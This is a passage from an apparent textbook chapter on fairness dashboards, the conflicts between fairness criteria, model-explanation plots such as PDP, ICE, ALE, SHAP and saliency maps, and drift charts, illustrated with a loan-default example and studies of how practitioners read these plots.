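*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source Google program of the same name that lets a user explore thresholds without writing code. The user loads a model and a dataset, names the column that holds the true outcome and picks one or two attributes to divide people by. The tool then lists the groups, each with its accuracy, error rates, confusion matrix, ROC curve and a threshold control. When the user moves a group's threshold, that group's figures change at once.

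The user can also enter a cost ratio, which states how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative, and ask the tool to find thresholds under one of five strategies:

| Strategy | What the tool looks for |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | The cheapest threshold for everyone together |
| Group thresholds | The cheapest threshold for each group separately |
| Demographic parity | Similar shares of each group predicted positive |
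| Equal opportunity | Similar shares of correct predictions among those predicted positive |
| Equal accuracy | Similar shares of correct predictions in each group |

The wording for equal opportunity follows Wexler and colleagues. Their paper cites Hardt and colleagues for the criterion, but the wording describes equal precision, which is not what Hardt and colleagues defined. A user should therefore check the confusion matrices afterwards to see which rate has become equal.

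In the worked example, two models use census data to predict whether a person has a high income. Men in the data are much more likely than women to have a high income. To reach demographic parity, the tool raises the threshold for men from 0.5 to about 0.75 and lowers it for women to between 0.3 and 0.4. The demonstration uses only 500 people, so a team should check such thresholds on other held-out data. In lending, a threshold that depends on an applicant's sex or race may also be illegal.

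The loan example shows how much such adjustments can reduce recall. To give good applicants in both groups the same chance of a loan, the lender has to bring group B's false positive rate down from 0.165 to 0.085. If it had only the yes-or-no flags, it could cancel 48% of group B's flags at random. Recall in group B would then fall from 0.57 to 0.29, and the model would catch about 88 of the 300 defaulters instead of 170. Raising group B's threshold would normally miss fewer defaulters, because it cancels the lowest-scoring flags first.

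Equalised odds requires equal recall as well. Hardt and colleagues show that randomising some decisions can achieve this, but the change may not help anyone. The lender could match the rates by leaving group B's decisions unchanged and making group A's worse. It would then flag about 580 more good applicants in group A and catch 33 fewer defaulters, but the bars on the chart would be level. A model that flags nobody also satisfies all three criteria. Neither problem is visible in a chart of gaps alone, so analysts should plot the rates themselves, before and after the change.

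### Other tools

The What-If Tool divides people by at most two attributes, which the user must choose. FairVis, presented by Cabrera and colleagues in 2019, accepts any combination of attributes and also suggests groups. Users build their own groups from histograms of the attributes. For each chosen metric, a strip plot marks every group's value along a line, which makes outlying groups easy to spot. Another view compares two groups in detail, including the balance of actual outcomes in each. To suggest groups, FairVis clusters similar people, identifies the attributes that best characterise each cluster and ranks the clusters by their performance on a metric. This can reveal a group nobody thought to check, but when many groups are compared, the worst will look bad partly by chance.

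Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 are code libraries that calculate metrics by group and include algorithms for reducing gaps between groups. Microsoft started Fairlearn, and volunteers now maintain it. It used to have an interactive dashboard, but its developers stopped working on it, so users mostly plot the metrics themselves. AI Fairness 360 offers more than 71 metrics, so it is easy to find one that makes a model look good.

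Newer products build the charts into other steps of model development. *InsightBoard* (2026) describes an add-on to the training monitor TensorBoard that plots gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds as a model trains, so users can see whether a rise in overall performance comes with a loss for one group. The paper presents the gaps as diagnostic signals, not final judgements. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a review of commercial software that builds models automatically, finds that Dataiku and DataRobot offer charts of performance and fairness by subgroup, while competing products give less detail.

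### Why the criteria conflict

In the loan data, 8.75% of group A and 15% of group B default. These shares are the groups' base rates, and when they differ, no imperfect model can satisfy every criterion. The definition of precision can be rearranged to show this, where π is the base rate:

false positive rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

Suppose the model had a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.60 in both groups. Because the groups have different base rates of default, its false positive rate would be 0.086 in group A and 0.159 in group B. The actual rates are 0.085 and 0.165, so the difference in base rates accounts for nearly all of the gap. Whether the gap is acceptable is a separate question, since an applicant who would repay is still about twice as likely to be refused a loan in group B as in group A.

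If the lender equalised the error rates, with a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in both groups, precision would be 0.37 in group A and 0.51 in group B. A flag would therefore be correct more often in group B. Predictive value parity means that the groups have equal precision and an equal share of correct decisions among people not flagged. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) describes it as a weaker version of calibration.

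Calibration itself conflicts with equal error rates for a similar reason. Let x be the average score of the people in a group who default and y the average score of those who repay. If the scores are calibrated within the group, its average score equals its base rate:

πx + (1 − π)y = π

Unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), only one π satisfies this equation for given values of x and y, so two groups with different base rates can't share the same x and y. If defaulters in both groups averaged 0.40, people who repay would have to average 0.058 in group A and 0.106 in group B. Equal error rates at every threshold would make x and y equal across the groups, so calibrated scores can't have equal error rates at every threshold when base rates differ. The error rates might still match at one threshold, or at thresholds chosen separately for each group.

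This conflict was central to a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As Cabrera and colleagues recount, journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was more likely to rate Black defendants as high risk, but a later study found that its scores were well calibrated for both Black and White defendants. Both findings can be true because the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ.

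FairVis displays base rates next to error rates to help with such cases. In the paper's example, the gap in false positive rates between African-American and Caucasian men is far larger than the gap in their base rates, and a hypothetical user takes this as a reason to investigate. That is reasonable, but the comparison is a poor test because the gap in false positive rates can exceed the gap in base rates even when precision and recall are equal. For the loan model, whose base rates differ by 6.25 points, the formula above gives false positive rates that differ by 7.3 points. It is more informative to compare the observed gap in false positive rates with the one the formula predicts.

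Calibration by group needs a separate chart, with a reliability curve for each group. Suppose 500 applicants score about 0.20 and 100 of them default, so the combined point is on the diagonal. Group A has 70 defaults among 400 applicants (17.5%), and group B has 30 among 100 (30%). The model slightly overestimates risk in group A and underestimates it in group B. It therefore appears to favour group B on this chart, but to disadvantage it on the chart of false positive rates. Correcting the calibration would raise group B's scores, flag more of its applicants and widen the gap in false positive rates.

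The precision chart, with bars at 0.41 and 0.38, suggests that the model treats the two groups almost equally, but the false positive rate chart, with bars at 0.085 and 0.165, suggests that it does not. A team that publishes only one of these charts has in effect chosen a fairness criterion without telling the reader.

### How practitioners use the tools

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched eleven practitioners use Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for the first time. Each had built a model to predict which pupils in Portuguese schools needed tutoring, and thought aloud while trying to assess its fairness. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. This often fails because other inputs can reveal the removed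 attribute. If practitioners also delete sex from the test data, they can no longer chart the model's results by sex.

Most participants copied example code from the documentation, and only one tried to reason about which metric or sensitive attribute to use. Five of the seven who had planned to predict a quantity switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. The toolkits therefore influenced both the questions participants asked and the charts they used. Several liked Fairlearn's now-discontinued dashboard because it let them scan for problems quickly and explain results to colleagues who don't write code.

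The participants had limited time and an unfamiliar task, so they may be more careful at work. But a survey that Deng and colleagues ran alongside the study suggests that practitioners are short of time at work too. Of 24 people who answered the question, 14 said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem, and only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness.

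Later interviews support this. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) reports that the 22 practitioners interviewed still struggle to apply the definitions and lack suitable tools. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), one interviewee defined fairness as "when data is accurate". But accurate data would not remove the gap in the loan example, where every count is already correct.

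### How chart design changes judgements

Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) tested how people react to fairness displays in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*. They asked 1,326 people to choose repeatedly between two investment models. One gave men and women the same return. The other earned more on average but favoured one sex. People who read the returns as text chose the fair model 49.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those who saw bar charts. A likely explanation is that people who see numbers tend to subtract one from the other, while a bar chart draws attention to the tallest bar.

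A second experiment did not clearly reproduce the result. With 410 people, eight wordings and four chart styles, the fair model did slightly better with bars (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). Gaba and colleagues argue that the results don't contradict each other, because the second experiment used only two levels of bias and the first used many. But a 15-point advantage that disappears under narrower conditions is weak support for a general rule about text and bars. The small reversal may also be due to chance. The analysis treated random resamples of the data as extra observations, which makes almost any difference look significant.

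Warnings had a clearer effect in a third experiment, where 209 people saw bar charts, some with a note saying that one of the models was unfair to a specific gender. Without a note, participants chose the fair model 38.0% of the time. That rose to 54.2% when the note was on the biased model and fell to 25.4% when it was wrongly on the fair one, even though the bars visibly contradicted it. An automatic "biased" label on a dashboard could therefore do harm if it is based on a noisy estimate from a small group. None of these choices had real consequences for the participants, who might study the bars more closely if their own money were at stake.

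The same laboratory later studied charts that show how each input affected a single decision. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people, most of them not experts, a loan model trained on data in which 31% of men and 11% of women qualified. Different people saw different designs. Those who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), and the researchers attributed this to their noticing more bias. People understood the model less well when the design left them to infer how much each input mattered. One of these designs had the lowest score for perceived bias and the highest for trust.

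Kaufman and colleagues varied the model and the charts separately. A fairer model raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations, and redrawing the chart so that people perceived less bias in the same model raised it by 0.19. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to choose a fairness display, since the display people find most reassuring may be one that hides bias.

Spotting the worst-off group is also easier than understanding why it is worst off. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested FairAware, a dashboard for software that suggests vacancies to job seekers, on 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard shows four metrics and a weighted overall score for each group. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically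 naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group.

The median score on a test of how the metrics worked rose only from 40% to 43% after participants used the dashboard. Time spent on the tasks predicted who found the right group, but test scores did not. How well people thought they understood the tool correlated only weakly with their scores (0.26) and more strongly with whether they had met fairness metrics before. The staff did no better than the job seekers. Verheyden and colleagues suggest building short quizzes into such tools. Regular users might do better, since the participants spent only about 17 minutes on the tasks and nothing depended on their answers.

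People's judgements of fairness also depend on what other information they are given. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, mostly with some technical background, to rate cancer-detection models used for two racial groups. Participants preferred models with equal accuracy for both groups when they were told that separate models for each group would be equally accurate, or were told nothing about separate models. When they were told that the separate models' accuracies differed by 10 percentage points, they gave the highest average rating to a joint model that kept this difference. They rated it above a model that raised the worse-off group's accuracy to match the other's, although nobody would lose from that change.

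Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models as a starting point and judged changes against it. If so, adding a baseline to a fairness chart can make a gap look legitimate. The sample was unusual because only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey finished it and passed the attention and consistency checks. Participants' preferences were weaker when the better-served group had supplied more of the training data, which gave them another possible cause for the gap.

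A display can also improve the decisions people make with a model's help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports this effect in simulated parole decisions, where participants saw a chart with a dashed line marking the model's overall bias. The researchers had no access to the real model and generated the charts from random numbers, so the result concerns how people respond to such charts. A team would still have to show that its own charts are accurate.

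### Biased labels and missing data

In every chart in this section, the recorded outcomes count as correct. Students at MIT used the What-If Tool to study a model that predicted whether police officers would frisk a person they had stopped. They had trained it on more than 150,000 records of police stops in Boston. The students checked the model for equal opportunity and concluded that it favoured White people and put Asian people at a significant disadvantage. But the "correct" answer in each record was the officer's own decision. If officers frisked one group without good reason, a model that copied them perfectly would have no errors in any group, so the charts would show equal error rates.

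Loan data have a related gap, because a lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to. If staff previously approved group B applicants only when they were exceptionally safe, the held-out data contain little information about the rest of group B, and the chart doesn't show that those people are missing.

Sometimes the data doesn't record which group people belong to. One of Deng and colleagues' participants pointed out that datasets in Sweden seldom record race. Categories can also leave people out. The investment charts in Gaba and colleagues' experiments showed returns for men and women only, and some non-binary participants said they were indifferent or fell back on the sex they were assigned at birth.

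Even with complete and accurate records, the charts can't identify the cause of a gap. Hardt and colleagues prove that different causal situations, which people might judge very differently, can produce the same combination of predictions, outcomes and groups. Group B might default more often because its members have less secure jobs, or because the lender charges them higher interest, which makes their loans harder to repay. The confusion matrices would be the same either way, and the lender would have to look at its interest rates to tell the two situations apart.

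## Plots that explain what a model responds to

A chart of error rates can show that the loan model wrongly flags more people in group B, but not which inputs raise their scores. Analysts use explanation plots to find those inputs. To make most of these plots, they change the inputs and record how the score changes, so they don't need to understand the model's internals. The plots describe the model, not the causes of default, so a score that falls as income rises doesn't mean that paying people more would prevent defaults.

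| Plot | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much worse does the model predict without the information in this input? |
| Partial dependence | How does the average score change as this input changes? |
| Individual conditional expectation (ICE) | How does each applicant's score change as this input changes? |
| Accumulated local effects (ALE) | How does the score respond, on average, to small and realistic changes in this input? |
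| SHAP summary plot | How far does each input move each applicant's score from the average? |
| Saliency map | Which parts of an image most affect the model's output? |

### Permutation importance

To measure the importance of income, software shuffles the income values among the held-out applicants, leaves the other columns unchanged and measures the model's performance again. If the AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.76, the permutation importance of income is 0.08. The usual chart has one bar for each input.

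The bars mislead when two inputs carry the same information. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) includes a proof that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling an input raises the average squared error by 2 × coefficient² × the input's variance. Suppose the lender accidentally includes income twice and the software splits the coefficient evenly between the copies. Each copy then has half the coefficient and a quarter of the importance, although the model relies on income as much as before. A reader could easily conclude from the chart that income hardly matters.

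### Partial dependence and individual curves

A partial dependence plot traces the average score as one input changes. The software sets that input to the same value v for every applicant, keeps their other inputs as they are, and averages the n scores:

PD(v) = (1 / n) × sum over applicants i of f(v, other inputs of applicant i)

Here f is the model. The software repeats this for a series of values and joins the results with a line. Suppose the lender wants to know how the score depends on the length of the loan, and tries three lengths on four applicants:

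| Applicant | Score at 1 year | Score at 3 years | Score at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, first | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Salaried, second | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Self-employed, first | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Self-employed, second | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Increasing the loan length from one year to five lowers the score by 0.10 for the two salaried applicants and raises it by 0.10 for the two self-employed applicants. The partial dependence plot averages the four scores, so it shows a flat line at 0.15 and loan length appears not to matter. An ICE plot would show the opposite effects because it draws a separate line for each applicant. Two lines would fall and two would rise, crossing in the middle.

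In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced ICE plots to deal with this kind of cancelling. In one demonstration, they simulated 1,000 cases in which an input had a slope of +5 or −5, depending on whether another input was positive or negative. The partial dependence plot of a model trained on these data suggested no meaningful relationship, while the ICE plot showed separate rising and falling lines.

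A model of house prices in Boston showed a milder version of this effect. On average, the predicted price barely changed with the age of the houses in a district. But when the lines for individual districts were shifted to start from the same point, some rose and others fell. Colouring the lines by house size suggested a reason. Age tended to raise the predicted price in districts with larger houses and lower it in the rest.

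If an input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs, all the ICE lines have the same shape and differ only in height. But as *VINE* (2019) points out, the lines cover one another when there are thousands of cases. The lender can plot the lines for a random 200 of its 10,000 applicants and still have the software calculate all 10,000 lines and count those that rise.

### Inputs that move together

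Age and length of credit history are correlated, which makes both partial dependence and permutation importance less reliable. To calculate partial dependence at age 20, the software sets everyone's age to 20, including that of a 60-year-old with 35 years of credit history. No 20-year-old can have a credit history that long, so the training data included nobody like this, and the model's score for this person is close to arbitrary. That score still counts towards the average as much as any other.

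Averaging the scores of only real applicants aged about 20 would avoid scoring applicants who couldn't exist. But those applicants also have short credit histories, so the resulting line would mix the effect of age with that of credit history length.

ALE plots, which Apley (2016) proposed in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, avoid both problems by making only small changes to real cases:

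1. Divide the applicants into narrow age bins.
2. Score each applicant in a bin twice, once with their age set to the bin's lower edge and once to its upper edge.
3. Average the differences within the bin.
4. Add up these averages from the youngest bin onwards, and shift the line so that its mean is zero.

If the average difference is −0.02 between 20 and 25 and −0.01 between 25 and 30, the line falls by 0.03 from 20 to 30. Credit history cancels out because each applicant's history is the same in both scores.

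Apley compared the plots on simulated data with two strongly correlated inputs, where the outcome was the first input plus the square of the second. In 50 repetitions with a neural network, the ALE lines were always close to the true straight line and curve. Many of the partial dependence lines were too inaccurate to be useful, even though the networks predicted almost as well as the noise in the data allowed. Good performance on held-out data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's partial dependence plot is accurate. ALE plots also need less computation: with 50 values of the input, partial dependence needs 25 times as many model predictions.

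ALE is also an average, so its curve would be flat in the loan-length example if each bin held equal numbers of salaried and self-employed applicants. Apley advises against interpreting any single-input curve alone when the effect of one input depends strongly on another.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to importance scores. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, they argue that methods that shuffle an input freely are flawed because they force the model to extrapolate. Their alternatives include knockoffs, which are artificial versions of an input that keep its correlations with the others. Such restricted measures tend to show how much an input adds to what the other inputs already reveal, so an exact duplicate of income would have no importance. An analyst who wants to know whether the model uses income at all may still prefer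 the ordinary shuffle.

### Shapley values and SHAP plots

A Shapley value divides the credit for one prediction among the inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way to share a payoff among players who earned it together. For an applicant and a set S of inputs, let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values taken from other applicants. With d inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

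φ(j) = sum over sets S without j of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. This is the average change in the score when j joins the others, over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose a simplified loan model uses only income and debt, and the average score is 0.10. One applicant has a low income and large debts:

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Average score |
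|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Income only | 0.20 |
| Debt only | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.34 |

Income adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.18 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.14. Debt adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.14 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.10. The two values sum to 0.24, the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

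With 7 inputs there are 128 possible sets, and with 20 there are more than a million, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of sets. SHAP is the best-known software of this kind. Its summary plot has a row for each input, and each row has a dot for each applicant. A dot's horizontal position is the Shapley value, and its colour shows whether the input is high or low. If the low-income dots are on the right of the income row, low incomes raise the score. The rows are usually in order of average absolute Shapley value.

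The horizontal axis often shows log-odds instead of probability, so a value of 0.14 may not mean 14 percentage points. The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compared this applicant only with people it had previously refused, and their average score was 0.30, the contributions would add up to 0.04 instead of 0.24.

Like partial dependence, filling in inputs from other applicants can create applicants who could not exist. Some versions of SHAP take the values from similar applicants instead. This keeps the cases realistic, but an input the model never uses can then get credit for a prediction because it is correlated with one the model does use.

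### Writing down the expectation first

People can find a story to fit almost any curve once they have seen it. To use an explanation plot as a test, the analyst should write down what the model ought to do before looking. For the lender, that might be an expected direction and a forbidden dependence:

- With everything else equal, a rise in income within the normal range should not increase anyone's score.
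- Changing an applicant's recorded sex should not change the score at all.

To check that scores never rise as an input increases, the software calculates an individual conditional expectation (ICE) line for every applicant and counts the lines that rise. A partial dependence plot would be a weaker test because it shows only the average, which could fall while the scores of 500 people rose. To check whether changing an applicant's sex alone changes the score, the software scores every applicant twice, once with each sex. The lender still has to compare error rates between groups, because other inputs can reveal sex.

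This kind of expectation can also expose leakage, in which an input contains information about the outcome that won't be available when the model is in use. Suppose a lender sends the files of defaulted loans to a collection agency, and 10% come back without a date of birth. A clean-up script fills the gaps with 38, the average age. Of 10,000 applicants, 1,000 defaulted. 200 applicants are really 38, and 20 of them defaulted. The script records about 98 other defaulters as 38, so 118 of the 298 people recorded as that age defaulted, or 40%, compared with 9% at other ages.

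A flexible model associates age 38 with a high risk of default. The held-out data contain the same fault, so the ROC curve looks better than it should. If the analyst has written down that risk should change gradually with age, a tall spike at 38 in a partial dependence plot contradicts that expectation. The plot can't show whether the spike comes from leakage or from something real about 38-year-olds. To find out, the analyst can look up the records that the script altered, all of which are defaults. If the lender used the model without noticing the fault, the model would flag many genuine 38-year-olds for no good reason.

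The plot won't show the spike if the software calculates the curve only at 30, 35, 40 and so on, because the spike falls between those values.

### How data scientists read these plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted almost the same fault in American census data used to predict who earned more than $50,000. They changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, then watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore the data and the model. Five had SHAP plots, and the other six had a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a plot of the curves shows exactly how the model works.

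Four of the 11 noticed something odd about age 38. One of the others remarked on the peak and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The researchers had arranged six problems in all:

| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 and might not suit current use | 10 |
| A handful of misclassified cases is too few to show how to improve a model | 8 |
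| Missing ages filled in as 38 | 4 |
| Two inputs for the same thing (education) | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 |

The two problems that most participants noticed could be recognised without studying a curve closely. These counts are generous, because any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

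Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared most important. People who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model just as ready for deployment. About two thirds of all participants gave it a favourable rating.

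Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis measured on charts of single predictions. For charts of a single input, 1.9% did so, and the same share did for charts of overall importance. Around half completely misunderstood each axis, often mistaking it for the model's prediction. People using the additive model read the charts more accurately than those using SHAP, but the two tools explained different models, so differences between the charts may not be the only reason.

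The survey participants could not explore the data themselves, and their answers had no real consequences. More experienced participants were somewhat more sceptical. Even so, the main finding is hard to dismiss, because people still approved the model when a chart had the wrong labels.

Developers now test their tools on users more often. In Chatzimparmpas and colleagues' survey, 36% of the visualisation techniques published up to September 2023 had no user evaluation, down from 51% three years earlier.

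### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

A chart with one bar per pixel would be unreadable, so for images, software colours the pixels instead. The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a category, such as "bird", would change if a pixel changed slightly. Other methods alter the gradient to give a cleaner picture. Some multiply it by the pixel's value. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, and GradCAM highlights broad regions using one of the network's last layers.

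A saliency map that neatly outlines the bird in a photo looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, working back from the output layer to the input. This destroys the model's ability to recognise anything, so a map that explains the model should change drastically.

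| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | Clear change |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Almost none |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Outline of the bird remained, but positive and negative values were scrambled |

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks did no better than chance on new images, but their Integrated Gradients maps of handwritten digits still traced the digits. An analyst could easily have mistaken these maps for explanations of a working model.

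One reason is that the background pixels in an image of a white digit on a black background are zero, so multiplying any gradient by the image leaves a picture of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model, produces images very similar to some saliency maps.

In response, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents modified methods whose maps lose most of the object's outline when the weights are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) defends several existing methods, including Integrated Gradients, and reports that those that pass gradients back through the network unaltered do respond to random weights. However, the maps in that comparison omitted the final multiplication by the image, which is the step that preserves the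 outline. The results are therefore compatible with the original criticism and suggest that analysts should look at the maps without that step.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the check, applying it to a new kind of image model and measuring the change with correlations rather than judging it by eye. But passing the check isn't enough to make a map trustworthy, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the check a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet.

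The masking test that one of Balayn and colleagues' participants proposed for kitchen pictures is more informative, because it checks a specific suspicion by seeing whether the score goes up.

### Explanations that disagree

Analysts who don't trust one explanation method often try several. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used these methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

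The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Two, LIME and a version of SHAP, alter a case and record how the prediction changes. The other four use gradients. One measure of agreement was the share of top-ranked inputs that two methods had in common. A stricter measure counted only inputs that had the same rank in both.

Agreement between methods varied greatly with the type of data. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For images divided into large patches, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90, but pixel by pixel, two of the gradient methods had a correlation of only 0.001. For the COMPAS data on reoffending, methods agreed better on which inputs were in the top five than on their order. The overlap in the top five is weak evidence of agreement, because the data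 have only seven inputs, so two random choices of five would have 71% of their inputs in common on average.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose the loan score falls as income rises to $60,000 and is flat after that. For an applicant who earns $90,000, the gradient for income is zero because a small change in income would not change the score. The Shapley value is negative because the applicant's income lowers the score compared with the average. Only the Shapley value helps explain why this applicant scored lower than most.

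Few practitioners resolved disagreements between explanations by asking which method suited their question. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. They commonly cited a method's theory or publication date (33% of reasons) or chose the explanation that matched their intuition (32%). Relying on intuition defeats the purpose of the check, since an explanation that contradicts it may be the one that reveals a fault. Of the 14 people who had met such disagreements in their own work, 7 used personal rules of thumb, 5 had no way to resolve them and 2 proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model.

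*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and treats explanations as one check among several. Such training might make a model easier to explain, but it could also remove a useful warning, because two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Manipulated explanations

A company that wants to hide its model's use of race or sex can also make these plots mislead people on purpose. LIME and SHAP rely on artificial cases, and researchers showed in 2020 that a model can appear unbiased on those cases while discriminating against real people. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes ways to make an input look harmless in a partial dependence plot by tampering with the data behind the plot, without touching the model.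 Readers are unlikely to notice. The survey cites an experiment in which manipulated explanations deceived many of the 140 participants.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, try to detect manipulated models by checking whether a model's outputs for the artificial cases are unusual compared with its outputs for similar real ones. On real datasets, their method detected models whose reasoning had been disguised and identified the concealed inputs. To use it, an auditor needs a separate set of realistic cases. Other defences make the artificial cases more realistic, so fewer of them describe impossible people. Baniecki and Biecek found few defences for plots that summarise a whole model, and none that clearly dealt with tampered data.

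*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews proofs that a company can disguise an unfair model, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model. It also cites a result that detecting such disguises is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Methods like Carmichael and Scheirer's can still catch particular disguises.

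An auditor can avoid much of the problem by relying less on explanations and more on the model's decisions about real applicants. A model that discriminates has to do so in those decisions, so they are harder to disguise than its Shapley values. The auditor should choose the applicants independently, because a company that supplies its own labelled data can select cases that make the model look fair.

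### Claims the plots can refute

An explanation plot is most useful for testing a claim that a single counterexample can disprove. The table applies to models and data that nobody has tampered with.

| Plot | Claim it can refute | What it only suggests |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | "A higher income never raises the score" | Which other input makes the lines differ |
| Partial dependence | "The model ignores income" | How income affects any particular applicant |
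| ALE | "The model ignores income among realistic applicants" | Whether some applicants respond in the opposite way |
| Permutation importance | "The model ignores income" | Whether an input with a short bar is dispensable |
| SHAP summary | "Income plays no part in these scores" | Why income matters, or whether it should |
| Saliency map | Very little without a further test | Which part of the image to mask |

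If the model ignored income, changing income alone could not change any score, so the partial dependence and ALE plots for income would be exactly flat and its permutation importance would be exactly zero. Any real departure from this shows that the model uses income, though it may not matter in practice if it comes only from impossible applicants. A nonzero exact Shapley value for income also shows this if the software fills in the missing inputs independently, but not if it fills them in from similar applicants.

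A model may still use an input whose average line is flat, because the input's effects on different applicants can cancel out, as they did for the length of the loan. Flat ICE lines don't rule this out either, because they cover only the applicants and values that the software tried. To guarantee that a model doesn't use an input directly, the lender has to leave that input out.

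## Charting live data to detect drift

Once the lender starts using its model, applicants and the economy can change while the model stays the same. Drift charts compare live data with a reference window, such as the training data or an earlier month. What they can reveal depends on what has changed and whether outcomes are known yet.

### Three kinds of change

| What changes | Loan example | Visible before outcomes arrive? |
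|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs (data drift) | An advertising campaign attracts younger applicants, who default as often as young applicants always have | Yes |
| The frequency of the outcome | A rival stops lending to risky borrowers, so more of them apply here | Partly |
| The relation between inputs and outcome (concept drift) | A recession makes people default at incomes that used to be safe | No, if the inputs stay the same |

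The last column broadly follows Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a paper on monitoring credit and fraud models.

Suppose the share of applicants who default rises from 10% to 15%, but defaulters still look like past defaulters. With a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10, the model now flags 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 17.5% of applicants instead of 15%. A weekly chart of the share flagged would show this increase long before any of these applicants default. But data drift could also raise the share, so the chart can't identify the cause.

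The three kinds overlap. In this example, 51% of flagged applicants default instead of 40%, so the old scores are too low and the relation between inputs and outcome has changed as well. A recession can also change who applies.

The wait for outcomes can be long. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives a common definition of default as three missed payments within 12 months. A bank that expects 5 defaults among 100 new customers therefore has to wait a year to check its prediction. Card fraud usually comes to light sooner, within days or weeks, when customers report charges they didn't make.

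### Charts of a single input

The usual first chart overlays two histograms of one input, one for the reference window and one for live data. Both need the same bins. They should also show shares instead of counts, or 500 live applicants will look insignificant beside 10,000 from training. Suppose the lender groups ages into four bands:

| Age | Training share | Live share | Training, cumulative | Live, cumulative |
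|---|---|---|---|---|
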